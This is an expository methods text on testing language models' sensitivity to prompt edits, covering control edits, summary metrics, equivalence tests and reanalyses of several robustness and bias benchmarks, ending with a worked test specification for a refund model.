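When an edit can go in two opposite directions, a signed regression measures which way the output moves. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the edit makes the person in a text a woman and −1 if it makes the person a man. Let $\Delta_i$ now be the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the control edit. The model is

$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

and the estimate of $\beta$ is the average of $d_i\Delta_i$. If swaps to female lower the log-odds by 0.6 and equally many swaps to male raise them by 0.4, the estimate is −0.5. Any shift that occurs regardless of the direction of the swap cancels out. For example, if editing a text always lowered the log-odds by 0.3, it would contribute −0.3 for swaps to female and +0.3 for swaps to male. A balanced two-way design therefore provides some protection against effects of rewording even without a control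 edit.

Yang and colleagues applied this to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Two Qwen3 models classified each biography by profession. Changing the person described to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Both drops were far larger than chance would explain.

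Swapping gender barely affected actual decisions, causing only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more flips than the control edit, because the models were usually so confident that a shift of 0.5 didn't change the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the small model's excess flips were no longer significant (p = 0.09), while the regression still easily detected the shift. The regression is the better test of whether a model associates professors with men, but measuring how many people would receive a different label requires the flip rate.

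### Effects that disappear beside a control edit

MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues, tests whether medical advice from language models depends on a patient's gender or writing style. They concluded that both influenced the models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 100 patient descriptions, two Llama models and three yes/no questions. Two of their four edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, one added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and one added expressive language.

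Comparing each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model with its matched control on five measures gave 120 tests. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for expressive language in the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. Because the five measures describe the same answers, counting each test separately makes effects seem rarer than they were. The edit exceeded its control on at least one measure in 2 of the 24 combinations.

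Yang and colleagues also tested each edit against the model's own random variation, by drawing ten answers to every prompt. This test found an effect in 14 of the 24 combinations, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the matched control. The 12 included the gender swap on two questions in the larger model and the uncertain phrases on every question in both models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this drop may come from a difference between the tests. The test against random variation checks whether two sets of sampled answers differ at all, while the test against the control checks whether one edit moved the answers further than another, which is harder to show with 100 descriptions.

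In DiscrimEval, a benchmark from Tamkin and colleagues (2023), a model makes yes/no decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on both Llama models and compared 14 profiles with a white 60-year-old man. In the larger model, changing the person's race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than its matched control in either model.

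That result is incomplete because the five measures record how much the answers changed but not the direction of change in the log-odds. Suppose a change of race raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while rewording raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. A test of size would find little or no difference between the two edits, even though the change of race has a consistent effect and the effects of rewording average to zero. DiscrimEval was designed to detect consistent effects, and Yang and colleagues had the data to test for them, since they recorded the log-odds for the reference profile, the changed profile and the rewording in every scenario. They considered their regression a poor fit because each profile is compared with a single reference. A paired test on the signed difference in log-odds between the changed profile and the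 rewording would avoid that difficulty.

The signed test would still need the control, because rewording can also shift answers consistently in one direction. In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, denied pain treatment more often to some groups of patients. After correction, 5 of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant, compared with 18 of the 28 matched rewordings, which left the patient's group unchanged.

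### Checking that the test works

A test that finds few effects might be unable to find any. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points above the matched control. As a negative control, they kept the same question and raised the patient's age by one year. In the larger model, none of the five measures detected an effect. In the smaller one, the change in Kullback–Leibler divergence was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the changes in the other four measures were not significant.

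These checks show that the test detects an enormous effect and mostly doesn't flag a trivial one. They give little information about effects of a few percentage points, which are the ones in dispute. The simulation includes smaller effects but models them as extra noise with no consistent direction, so it doesn't show how well the test detects a consistent bias. A more demanding positive control would use an edit with a known, modest effect.

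### What a null result leaves open

A model may be biased even if the measured effect does not exceed the control. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MedQA, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for the extra flips caused by swapping gender, so the data are compatible with either no extra effect or one of 3 points. That test used 919 questions, and much larger effects could go unnoticed with the 100 descriptions in MedPerturb or the 70 scenarios in DiscrimEval.

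The control edits may also have changed the meaning. One patient asks whether to worry about an ache in the arms after sneezing, and the targeted edit rewrites the message in expressive language. To match the size of that edit, GPT-5.2 wrote a long, formal control message that describes the ache as unlike "a sharp stab" and asks whether to "consider this urgent". The patient had written neither phrase, and both could reasonably affect medical advice. Yang and colleagues note that such changes in meaning inflate the control's effect and make the test too strict. This control also changed the style, which is a further problem when the targeted edit is to style. If expressive and formal language affect the model equally, the test will show no effect of expressive language.

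Violations of the expected response are still errors when the control produces just as many. Suppose a refund model denies 20 of 100 valid requests when the customer adds a hardship story, and 20 when the customer adds a neutral passage of the same length. Hardship is probably not the cause, but the 20 denials after a hardship story still break the shop's own rule. The equal counts suggest that the problem to fix is the model's general instability, not its response to emotion.

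The more powerful measures are often unavailable because they need the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Free text has no simple equivalent of these probabilities, and the providers of some models do not disclose them. Yang and colleagues give Claude as an example of such a model. An evaluator can estimate the probabilities from repeated answers, as in the test against random variation, but this takes many more calls.

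### Choosing a different control

A matched rewording suits edits that replace a few words. Other edits need a control that resembles them in some other way.

| Targeted edit | Possible control |
|---|---|
| Add a passage | Add a neutral passage of the same length |
| Delete a fact | Delete an irrelevant passage of the same length |
| Move a number past a limit | Change the number without crossing the limit |
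| Change the logic of a program | Rename variables and change the layout |
| Have a model rewrite the text | Have the model rewrite it back |
| Translate the prompt | Reword it in the original language |

In the refund example, a control for moving the purchase date from 20 to 40 days ago is to move it from 20 to 25, which changes the same number but stays within the 30-day limit. If the control also turned many grants into denials, the model would be reacting to the edited date without applying the limit.

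Li and colleagues masked the correct answer in the rewritten text and used a control of the second kind, masking a random stretch with the same number of words. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, masking the answer lowered the score by 37 to 65 points. The control lowered it by at most 13 points and in some cases slightly raised it. A rewording would have been a poor control because it removes no information. The random stretch is not ideal either, because it may contain only unimportant words, while the answer is often a name. Masking a different name would test more directly whether the score falls because the masked words are the answer.

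Ordinary rewording of program code can undo the feature under test. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) reworded a training set in which models choose between correct and faulty text or code. In all ten code questions inspected by hand, each wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, such as "<" in place of ">". A model asked to reword the code might repair the fault, so Xin allowed changes only to variable names, formatting and comments.

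When a language model writes the targeted edit, its habits become part of the edit. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. To measure how much a score depends on positive sentiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite replies to reverse the sentiment, and it nearly always corrected spelling mistakes as well. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a reply $y$ that is positive to begin with, they compare

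$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score, $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is the reply rewritten to be negative, and the outer $\text{Re}$ makes it positive again.

Suppose a positive tone adds 2 points to a reply's score and spelling mistakes subtract 1. A positive reply with mistakes scores 6. Rewriting it to be negative also corrects the mistakes, so the negative version scores 5 and tone seems to be worth only 1 point. Rewriting the negative version to be positive gives a reply without mistakes that scores 7, and the difference of 2 matches the true effect of tone. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of tone. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the model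 made replies longer whenever it made them positive.

### A same-language control for translation

Translation changes almost every token, so matching a control by the share of tokens changed makes little sense. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give the same written reasoning when asked the same question in different languages in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*. They split the reasoning into steps and scored how closely the steps matched between languages, from 0 to 1. Even when both answers were correct, the average score was only 0.50 to 0.63. But two pieces of reasoning in the same language can also differ, so the low scores alone don't show that language is the cause.

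As a control, Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each English question with as little overlap in wording as possible. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered the reworded questions under the same conditions as the translations, including an instruction naming the language to use. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the reasoning for the original English version matched the reasoning for the reworded version, and compared this with its average match to the reasoning in other languages. The English pair matched more closely in 272 of 337 questions, by 0.090 on average (95% interval 0.077 to 0.103).

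The comparison may be biased because the scale that converts raw similarities into scores differs between language pairs. Sun and colleagues estimated that this favoured the English pair by at most 0.024. Before the run, they had also set thresholds of 0.030 and 0.015 for two of their three question sets, and would have reported any smaller difference as not detectable. After they subtracted the estimated bias, the English pair's advantage ranged from 0.046 to 0.124 across the six combinations of model and question set, and it exceeded the threshold wherever they had set one.

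The control also showed that a common shortcut, comparing whole replies with a single similarity score, misses differences in reasoning whether or not the language changes. Among the pairs of replies in the top quarter by this score, 50.5–64.6% were not in the top quarter by step-by-step matching when the replies were in different languages, and 41.2–60.0% were not when both were in English.

Sun and colleagues used one rewording per question and never ran an identical prompt twice with random sampling. The control therefore can't show how much the result depends on the particular rewording, or how much the reasoning would vary without any edit. It also covers only two of the six models in the main study. The advantage ranged from 0.041 to 0.136 before the correction, so its direction is better established than its size.

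## How should sensitivity scores be summarised and compared between models?

Making ten edits to each of 500 questions gives an evaluator 5,000 comparisons per model, but most readers will see only one or two summary figures. Each figure omits some information, and the choice of figure can change which model looks more stable.

Suppose a model answers 80% of the source questions correctly. Under five harmless edits, it scores 81%, 80%, 79%, 78% and 72%, and its answers switch between correct and incorrect in 11% of all the pairs of source and edited questions.

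| Summary | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy | −2 points | Opposite changes that cancel |
| Flip rate (in correctness) | 11% | Whether answers got better or worse |
| Relative drop | 2.5% | The starting accuracy |
| Worst edit | 72% | The results of the other four edits |
| Range | 9 points | Whether the edits raised or lowered accuracy |
| Standard deviation across edits | 3.5 points | Whether accuracy fell on average |

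The average change in accuracy is the least informative summary, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. If accuracy is $A$ before an edit and $B$ after it, the share of questions whose correctness changed can lie anywhere between $|A-B|$ and the smaller of $A+B$ and $2-A-B$. For example, if accuracy is 80% both times, the average change is zero, but that share can be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

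### Relative drops

The relative drop divides the loss by the starting score:

$$1-\frac{s'}{s}$$

The relative drop in score is $(s - s')/s$, where $s$ is the score on the source input and $s'$ is the average score on its perturbed versions. Researchers first used this measure for deliberate attacks on models, which rarely raise the score. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) point out that harmless edits often raise it, which makes the results lopsided. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a relative drop of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a relative drop of −7. In an average, one such rise would cancel out eight of those falls.

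The formula also has no value when the source score is zero and the perturbed score is not, so evaluators leave those items out. This matters most when a model answers each source question once, because every source score is then 0 or 1. A score of 1 can only stay the same or fall, while a score of 0 either stays the same, which counts as a drop of 0, or rises, in which case the item is left out. The average relative drop can therefore never be negative, however many answers the edits correct.

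Dividing the two overall accuracies avoids the missing values, but the result still depends on the starting accuracy. A 4-point loss is a relative drop of 5% for a model that starts at 80% accuracy and 20% for one that starts at 20%. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 30% to 25% has lost its entire advantage over guessing, but its relative drop is only 17%.

Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's $h$ instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, which they divide by $\pi$ to keep it between −1 and 1:

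$$\frac{h}{\pi}=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{s'}-\arcsin\sqrt{s}\right)$$

The rise from 0.1 to 0.8 now gives +0.5 and the fall gives −0.5, and a source score of zero causes no difficulty. But the scale is uneven. If the source answer is right, one wrong answer among ten perturbed ones gives −0.20 and five give −0.50, so the first failure counts for 0.20 and the next four together for 0.30. A plain difference in percentage points is also symmetric and defined at zero, and it is easier to read.

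Their results show that averaging signed effects can hide changes in individual answers. They tested seven models on three datasets and reported both the signed effect and its absolute size. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the accuracy of Mixtral-Instruct fell from 39% to 36%. The average signed effect was −0.04, but the average absolute effect was 0.16, so the edits must have improved many answers and worsened others. Flan-T5-XXL had an absolute effect of only 0.06, but it answered just 13% of these questions correctly. A model that is usually wrong can look stable because replacing one wrong answer with another does not change its score.

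### The best and worst of ten edits

A range can be large even when no edit has any effect. Suppose a model answers each of 500 questions correctly with probability 0.8, independently each time, and ten edits leave that probability unchanged. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{500}}\approx0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten such scores is about 3.08 standard errors, or 5.5 points. The gap widens as the evaluator adds edits.

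| Edits with no effect | Expected range, 500 questions | Expected range, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |

The worst-case score has the same bias. In the ten-edit example, the lowest score will average about 2.8 points below the true accuracy.

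These figures assume that every question is equally uncertain. Real models usually answer many questions the same way each time, which reduces the noise. If two runs disagree on the correctness of only 6% of questions, the expected range for ten edits and 500 questions is about 2.4 points. An evaluator can measure this baseline by running the unedited questions ten times, then report the range of those scores next to the range across edits.

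Noise also inflates the variance across edits, but the expected variance doesn't grow with the number of edits, and the evaluator can estimate the noise from repeated runs and subtract it. The worst case is still the right summary if users may meet any of the wordings and a single bad one would do serious harm. The evaluator can estimate it fairly by using one set of runs to find the worst edit and a fresh set to measure that edit's effect.

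### Fifteen edits in *Brittlebench*

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. Six edits change words or spacing, for example by adding typos, deleting words such as "of" and "to", or splitting words. Three pad the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or new lines. Three add material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and three paraphrase the question. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and later ran a smaller test on three more models.

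Their expected relation is invariance. An edit qualifies if it keeps the correct answer the same and preserves the information needed to find it. To check the four riskiest edits, they had three experts read 35 examples of each on each benchmark and GPT-5 judge 2,400 examples. GPT-5 found five in which the edit had removed or changed something crucial, for instance by splitting "greater than", and they conclude that 99.8% of the edits preserved the meaning.

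The true figure may be lower. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators on 94% of the examples that both judged. If GPT-5 flagged almost none of those examples, as in the larger sample, the annotators must have flagged about 6%. If 6% of the edited questions had become unanswerable and a model had to guess among four options on those, a model with 79% accuracy would lose about 3 points from the faulty edits alone. Claude lost 4.3 points to typos, so faulty edits could explain a good part of that loss.

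Averaged over all the edits, without worked examples in the prompt, Claude's accuracy fell by 1.5 points, GPT-5's by 4.0 and the open models' by 1.1 to 2.8. The abstract gives a maximum loss of 12%, but some of the detailed results show larger losses. Those results also have different starting accuracies for the open models, such as 81.5% instead of 54.8% for Qwen3 32B. This is probably because the main results for open models use the probabilities of the answer options, while the appendix describes models that write out their reasoning first. Since the scoring method can strongly affect measured variance, drops from the two sets shouldn't be mixed.

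The team also tried two tasks with free-form output. On HumanEval, word-level edits reduced Qwen 32B's pass rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code. This drop is weak evidence about programming ability, although a user would still get a program that doesn't run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding material to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 11.8 points, so even the direction of the effect depends on the task.

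### Largest drops and ranges under noise

Romanou and colleagues also report the largest drop and the range within each group of edits. The table compares these with the average drop, calculated from their detailed results for prompts without worked examples.

| Model and group of edits | Average drop | Largest drop | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, words and spacing | 3.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
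| GPT-5, words and spacing | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, padding | −0.2 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, padding | 9.5 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrases | −2.6 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The largest drop and the range are often identical because the range includes the unedited score. When every edit lowers accuracy, the two columns contain the same number, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. When every edit raises accuracy, as the paraphrases do for Llama, the largest drop is zero and the range equals the largest improvement.

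Both measures also favour groups with fewer edits. The range for words and spacing covers seven scores (six edits and the original), and each of the other ranges covers four. If all the scores differed only by independent noise of equal size, the range for words and spacing would still be about 31% larger than the others on average.

The confidence intervals don't correct for this. Romanou and colleagues calculated them by resampling the six benchmarks, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, not on the questions within each benchmark or random variation between runs. For GPT-5 under padding, the largest drop is 0.8 points, with an interval from 0 to 10.9. A range can't be negative, so an interval above zero isn't evidence that the edits had an effect.

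Losses as large as Llama's 21.6 points are far larger than noise could plausibly produce. Claude's 0.4-point range under paraphrases could easily be noise, and so could a difference of that size between two models.

### Rankings and shares of variance

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change, including a swap between two adjacent models. Three of the six models had average accuracies between 46.9% and 48.7%, and models this close can swap places by chance. If a ranking contained two separate pairs of models with equal ability, noise alone would change the order 75% of the time.

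The rank correlations are more informative, since swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six still leaves a correlation of 0.94. Padding with quotation marks reduced the average correlation to 0.67, and padding with new lines reduced it to 0.63, which suggests that these edits affect some models more than others. Adding spaces around punctuation left it at 0.91. To judge the 63%, a reader would need to know how often the order changes when the evaluator resamples the questions without editing them.

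Romanou and colleagues then split the variance of correctness into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first part measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

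The variance that comes from the prompt is easier to interpret when doubled, because it then equals the probability that a model gets one of two randomly drawn versions of a question right and the other wrong. For a model that is right half the time, the total variance is 0.25. If half of that comes from the prompt, the model's correctness differs between two versions on about 25% of questions, even though its average accuracy may fall by only 2 or 3 points.

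The share can also make one model look more brittle than another even when its answers change less often. A model with 50% accuracy and a 20% share gives answers that differ in correctness on 10% of questions. A model with 95% accuracy and a 50% share does so on fewer than 5%, because its total variance is much smaller.

Random variation between runs is also counted in the prompt's share. If a model answered every question correctly with probability 0.8 and the 15 edits had no effect, the calculation would still attribute about 94% of the variance to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe the share as an upper bound. This matters more for GPT-5 than for open models scored from answer probabilities, which involve no random sampling.

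On MMLU and GPQA, the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have reached similar levels of competence and differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, whose questions are very difficult, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for the smaller models, because a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to change its choice when the wording changes.

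### Sampling wordings to estimate a mean and a variance

An evaluator can also treat the wordings as a population and draw a random sample from it. *RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's mean score over all acceptable wordings and the variance around that mean. It also gives a four-step procedure for choosing how many wordings to sample.

1. Choose an acceptable error, which they set at 0.01, or 1 percentage point.
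2. Define the population, for example all combinations of several instruction phrasings, answer labels and layouts.
3. Run one inexpensive reference model on 100 random wordings and treat its mean score as the truth. Then draw many smaller subsets from the 100 and find the smallest size at which 95% of the subset means fall within 0.01 of that score.
4. Test every model on a random sample of that size and report the distribution of its scores.

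They applied this to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reference. The models' score distributions often overlapped, so a developer could have chosen a wording that favoured a particular model. On MMLU, mean scores ranged from 75% to 86%. The variance was close to zero for two models and 0.0031 for the model with the lowest mean, which is a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points.

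This difference in spread makes the choice of reference model important. Estimating the mean to within 1 point 95% of the time takes four wordings when the standard deviation is 1 point, and about 120 when it is 5.6 points. Lior and colleagues found that different models needed different sample sizes on the same benchmark, so a sample size based on a stable reference model may be too small for an unstable one.

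The procedure also underestimates the number of wordings needed when that number is large, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 wordings used to calculate the true value. A subset of all 100 therefore has zero error. For a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the rule would stop at about 55 wordings instead of 120.

The acceptable error is less suitable for the variance. Lior and colleagues apply the same limit of 0.01 to it, but the largest variance in their results is 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would fall within the limit for every model. An evaluator who wants to compare the models' stability needs a separate limit, such as a percentage of the standard deviation. With ten wordings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter.

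### Showing that an edit makes no difference

A small or noisy test will give a p-value above 0.05 for almost any edit, yet evaluators often read such a p-value as evidence that the model ignored the edit. If accuracy falls by 0.4 points with a standard error of 2.6, the 95% interval runs from a rise of 4.7 points to a fall of 5.5, so the result isn't significant but doesn't rule out a serious loss.

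An evaluator can use an equivalence test to support a claim of invariance. The evaluator sets a margin beforehand, equal to the largest average change that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. Suppose the margin is 2 points and accuracy falls by 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.8. The estimate is 3 standard errors from a rise of 2 points (p = 0.001) and 2 standard errors from a fall of 2 points (p = 0.023). Both p-values are below 0.05, so the test supports equivalence.

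*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes that the same test can be run more simply by checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.7, inside the limits of −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error. If the standard error were above about 1.2 points, the interval would be too wide to fit inside the margin even if the measured change were exactly zero, so the evaluator can tell in advance when a test is too small.

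Combining the two kinds of test gives four possible results.

| | Equivalence shown | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Significant change | Real but negligible effect | Sensitive |
| No significant change | Robust | Inconclusive |

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used this scheme to test 29 measures that language models use to grade scientific peer reviews. It compared 674 human reviews with 4,044 rewrites that kept the content but changed the style. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 measures were sensitive, six were robust and none fell into the other two groups. Rewritten reviews gained 0.38 points for comprehensiveness on a scale of 0 to 5, but lost 1.19 points for analytical depth on another system's scale of 1 to 10.

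Their margin was 0.2 standard deviations of the score differences, a convention used when no practical limit is available. This margin can be too small for measures that barely vary. One rating of relevance rose by only 0.012 points on a scale of 0 to 5 and still failed, because its margin was also 0.012. Few users would care about so small a change. A margin in the units of the score, based on how people use it, would avoid this problem. Chun and Elkins, for example, set a margin of 3 percentage points in the approval rate.

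A margin chosen after the results are known supports a weaker claim than one chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would satisfy and treats it only as a bound on the effects the data exclude. In one comparison with 33 items, the estimated change was −0.08 standard deviations but the bound was 0.43, so the paper calls the result inconclusive.

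In a very large test, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) reports that conventional tests often find a significant change after an irrelevant edit to a yes/no question. It proposes comparing the new wording with a set of wordings the user already considers equivalent, rather than with a single original. A change is then judged against the usual variation among those wordings. This is sensible for detecting unusual edits, but if a model is unstable under all wordings, large changes will count as normal.

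Average accuracy can stay equivalent while individual answers change, because flips from correct to incorrect can offset flips from incorrect to correct. An evaluator who claims item-level invariance needs a second margin, such as a limit on how far the flip rate may exceed the disagreement between repeated runs.

### Comparing two models

If an edit has a significant effect on one model but not on another, the models may still be equally sensitive. Suppose accuracy falls by 1.8 points in model A and 1.2 points in model B, each with a standard error of 0.8. Only model A's fall is significant. The two falls differ by 0.6 points, and if the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.6 to 2.8. The evaluator has to test the difference directly, using the same questions and edits for both models.

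The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and found that worked examples in the prompt considerably reduce sensitivity, whereas Romanou and colleagues conclude that they often increase it. The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Qin and colleagues break down the score of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words and track how these contributions shift when the prompt template changes. Romanou and colleagues measure accuracy, and their results are mixed. With examples, padding lowered accuracy more in all three Qwen models, but the average drop over all edits was smaller in four of the six open models.

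Qin and colleagues also found that most of the important contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, which no summary of outputs can show. The instability may indicate that other edits would change the answer, but it doesn't violate an expectation that concerns only the answer.

### Reporting invariance and directional results together

A model that always gives the same answer never flips, as in the refund example, and would also pass every equivalence test above. Comparing models therefore also requires results from edits that should change the answer.

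MORPH-1K, introduced in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, shows how much an invariance test can measure on its own. The benchmark contains 1,000 short moral cases, spread over four social settings and 50 combinations of moral concerns. It adds five kinds of noise to the cases: an unrelated story (positive, neutral or negative, counted as three kinds), irrelevant details within the case, and an unrelated earlier conversation. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each case three times per version.

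The noise changed the number of features listed for most combinations of model and condition, but the content of the lists stayed similar. The average similarity between the lists for the clean and noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, where 1 means identical. As a floor, the researchers used the average similarity within 500 random pairs of unrelated cases, which was 0.57 to 0.69 depending on the model. They also tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored near or below that floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

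The floor helps detect a model that gives generic answers. A model that listed the same features for every case would have a floor of 1, because its lists for unrelated cases would also match. The gap between 0.80 and the floor therefore shows that the models respond to large differences between cases.

The paper gives no similarity for repeated runs of the same clean case. If that figure were 0.82, a score of 0.80 would mean that noise had almost no effect, but if it were 0.95, the effect would be considerable. The test also has no edits that add or remove a single morally relevant fact, so a model could pass the noise test and still overlook such a fact. An evaluator could check for this by adding one, such as a promise that the person in the case has made, and requiring the model to list it.

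Which of two models is better may depend on how the models will be used. Suppose model A wrongly changes 2% of its answers after harmless edits but misses 60% of the changes it should make, while model B wrongly changes 6% and misses 10%. If one case in ten contains a change that matters, A errs in 7.8% of cases and B in 6.4%. If only one case in a hundred does, A errs in 2.6% and B in 6.0%. An evaluator who publishes both error rates lets readers account for the mix of cases they expect and how serious each error would be in their own use.

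## What does a complete specification contain, and when should it be fixed?

With a complete specification, someone else can run the test, judge the replies and reach the verdict without asking the evaluator anything. The table gives such a specification for the two refund edits. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real shop would choose its own based on the cost of a wrong decision. The grant rate is the share of runs in which the model grants the refund.

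| Field | Edit A: story added | Edit B: 20 days becomes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One named model version; English requests for items bought 20 days ago | Same |
| Generation | A named model writes 80 to 100 words from a stored prompt; code adds them to the end of the message | Code changes the number of days |
| Fixed properties | Purchase date, item, refund rule, instructions, temperature, order record | Same, except that the purchase date changes in both the message and the order record |
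| Validation | Two people who have seen no replies reject stories that mention dates, delivery or the state of the goods | Code searches for a second, conflicting date; one person reads each request |
| Expected relation | The decision stays *grant* | The decision turns from *grant* to *deny* |
| Judge | A named version of the extraction program; store credit counts as *deny* | Same |
| Tolerance | The grant rate moves by less than 2 percentage points either way | The grant rate falls by more than 90 points |
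| Control edit | A neutral passage of the same length | 20 days becomes 25 |
| Items and repeats | 400 requests, five runs of each version | Same |
| Exclusions | Retry a rejected edit once, then drop the request; leave out unreadable replies; report both numbers | Same |
| Validity checks | At least 300 requests remain; the model version never changes; at most 1% of replies to any version are unreadable; the judge matches hand labels on at least 198 of 200 replies | Same |
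| Analysis | Subtract each request's grant rate after the edit from its rate before, average over requests, and compute a 90% interval | Same |
| Decision rule | *Invalid* if a check fails. Otherwise *met* if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, *violated* if it lies wholly outside, and *inconclusive* if it does neither | Same |

Each request has five versions (the source, two edits and two controls), so the plan takes 400 × 5 × 5 = 10,000 runs. Hassell and colleagues' software for auditing judges requires a similar declaration for each edit.

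Both edits use the same measure, the fall in the grant rate, which should be near 0 points for Edit A and near 100 for Edit B. Opposite changes can cancel in an average, but little cancellation is possible here. If the model grants the request in 99% of the source runs, requests it grants only after the story is added can offset at most 1 point of losses.

The control edits help explain a violation but don't affect the verdict. The scope limits what the evaluator can claim. Edit B compares 20 days with 40, so a model could meet the expectation and still decide wrongly on day 31.

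### From results to a verdict

These invented results show how the decision rule works.

| Edit | Fall in grant rate (points) | 90% interval | Validity checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.2 | Passed | Expectation met |
| A | 6.0 | 4.5 to 7.5 | Passed | Expectation violated |
| A | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 | Passed | Inconclusive |
| A | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.1 | Model version changed | Invalid test |
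| B | 96.0 | 94.4 to 97.6 | Passed | Expectation met |
| B | 62.0 | 58.1 to 65.9 | Passed | Expectation violated |
| B | 91.0 | 88.7 to 93.3 | Passed | Inconclusive |

The interval in the third row excludes zero, so the story's effect would be significant in an ordinary test. The verdict is still inconclusive, because the true fall could be more or less than 2 points. More requests would narrow the interval, but the evaluator has to declare beforehand how many to add and when to stop, because otherwise they could keep adding requests until they got the verdict they wanted.

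In the fourth row, the provider replaced the model between the source runs and the edited runs, so the verdict is *invalid*. The grant rate barely moved, but the verdict would be the same if it had fallen by 6 points.

The shop might accept the model only if it meets both expectations. Testing two edits then doesn't raise the chance of wrongly accepting it, because failing either test leads to rejection. Accepting a model that passes at least one of several tests would instead make a lucky pass more likely with each added test.

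### What fixing the specification prevents

Suppose 50 of the 2,000 replies to Edit A offer store credit and none of the replies to the source requests do. Counting store credit as *deny* rather than *grant* adds 2.5 points to the fall in the grant rate. Either reading is defensible, but the difference exceeds the tolerance, so an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the replies can determine the verdict.

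Evaluators have similar freedom in choosing the edit and the measure. With four versions of the story, two judges and three measures, there are 24 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, at least one would do so 71% of the time. The analyses share data, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. An evaluator who wants the model to look stable can use the same freedom to pick the mildest version of the story.

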